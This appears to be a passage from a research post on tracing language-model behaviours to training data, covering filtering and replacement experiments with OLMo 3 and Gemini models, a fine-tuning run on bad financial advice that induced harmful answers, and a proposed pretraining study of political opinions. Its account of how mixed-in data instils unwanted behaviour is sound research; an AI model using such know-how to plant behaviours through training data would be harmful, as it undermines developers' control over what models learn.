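The methods did work when the researchers knew the source of a behavior. They trained the model on 6,000 examples of bad financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The middle column of the table is calculated from their counts.

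| Examples removed | Bad advice as share of what remained | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18.7% |
| 6,000 at random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Top 6,000 by EK-FAC | 29% | 12.2% |
| Top 6,000 by activations | 32% | 6.1% |
| Top 6,000 by probe | 24% | 2.7% |
| Top 6,000 by language-model judge | 3% | 0% |

Removing half the examples at random halved the amount of bad advice but kept its share the same, and most of the harmful behavior remained. Lowering the share usually reduced harmful behavior much more. EK-FAC left less bad advice in the training data than the activation method did, yet the resulting model gave twice as many harmful answers. Either the examples EK-FAC missed had an unusually strong effect, or the two training runs differed by chance.

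Rosser and Lee suspect that removal failed for the other habits because those habits already belonged to an assistant character the model had learned earlier, which almost any fine-tuning brings out. When they fine-tuned on coding problems alone, the model still showed the liberal lean. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 3 goes through a stage of training on 100 billion tokens that include example instructions and reasoning, so it has already seen text like the fine-tuning set. Removal worked somewhat better when they started from a version without that stage, especially for the habit of validating feelings.

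If code alone brings out a liberal lean, political text in OLMo 3's fine-tuning set may not have caused the model's lean, despite the correlation of 0.96 between its stances and that set. But some of the apparent lean may arise because a fine-tuned model gives usable answers more often. By the researchers' test, 14.5% of the starting model's responses were usable as an assistant's answers, compared with 49% after fine-tuning. When they counted only usable responses, the gap between the two models narrowed for every habit.

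The judge may also have chosen the wrong examples. Its published instructions were to ignore a document's topic and look for patterns such as deference and hedging, which is an unlikely way to find the source of a political lean. At the 2.5% rate that Ceron and colleagues found in post-training data, the sample would have had about 600 politically leaning examples. Removing 2,500 examples could have eliminated all of them, but only if they ranked near the top.

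Readers raised other objections in the comments. Rosser and Lee had reported that deleting bold markers from the training data didn't reduce the model's use of bold. One commenter's quick replication found that deleting them from the right part of the data did reduce it. The replication's starting model already used bold 69% of the time, far more than in the original experiment, though the commenter warned that the test questions may have differed. Another commenter suggested that the features that bring out a character are spread too thinly across the dataset for any filter to recognize. A third pointed out that the boundary between late pretraining and fine-tuning has blurred, so a filter on the fine-tuning set can miss similar examples from the earlier stage.

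### Replacing documents instead of removing them

Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* applies the redundancy argument to experiments like this one. The researchers therefore replaced answers as well as removing them.

Researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's data. When they used answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model's responses often expressed doubt that the year was 2026. This mostly disappeared when they used OLMo's original answers instead. When they mixed the two sets at random, the doubt rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers.

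The researchers then selected the 734 prompts where Gemini's or OLMo's answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with OLMo's removed the doubt, but dropping the prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect. So the share of Gemini answers predicted the behavior well, but someone who only tested removing the most relevant 7% of the data would have concluded that those examples hardly mattered.

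Arithmetic accounts for some of the difference. If 700 texts favor a proposal and 300 oppose it, removing 100 supporting texts lowers support from 70% to 67%. Rewriting those 100 to oppose the proposal lowers it to 60%, a drop three times as large. The gap in the Gemini experiment was more than threefold, perhaps because the remaining Gemini answers contained milder signs of the same doubt.

### What a study of opinions would need

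No published study appears to have traced a model's political or moral opinions to documents in its pretraining corpus. Rosser and Lee's tests of liberal lean and friendliness to China come closest, but they covered only fine-tuning. Ceron and colleagues leave the effect of modifying the training data to future work.

Such a study would have to remove or replace large groups of documents and train new models from scratch. A corpus of 100 million documents with RefinedWeb's proportions would contain 355,000 texts that oppose restrictive financial policy and 145,000 that support it. The table shows how often a model would oppose the policy after each removal or replacement if its answers matched the proportions of opposing and supporting texts.

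| Change to the corpus | Predicted opposition |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| Remove the 1,000 most influential opposing texts | 71% |
| Remove half the texts on each side | 71% |
| Remove 210,000 opposing texts | 50% |
| Rewrite 105,000 opposing texts to support the policy | 50% |

If removing 1,000 texts noticeably reduced opposition, a few sources would have influence far out of proportion to their number. If halving both sides changed the balance of the answers, the total number of documents would matter as well as each side's share. The researchers should also remove the 210,000 documents that an attribution method ranks highest, whatever their subject. If that lowered opposition more than removing the texts that openly oppose the policy did, much of the model's view would come from documents that a stance count leaves out.

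This kind of removal depends on finding the texts. A classifier that caught only 75% of the texts opposing the policy would leave about 89,000 of them in the corpus. A researcher who believed they were all gone would still be training on text in which 38% of the positions opposed the policy.
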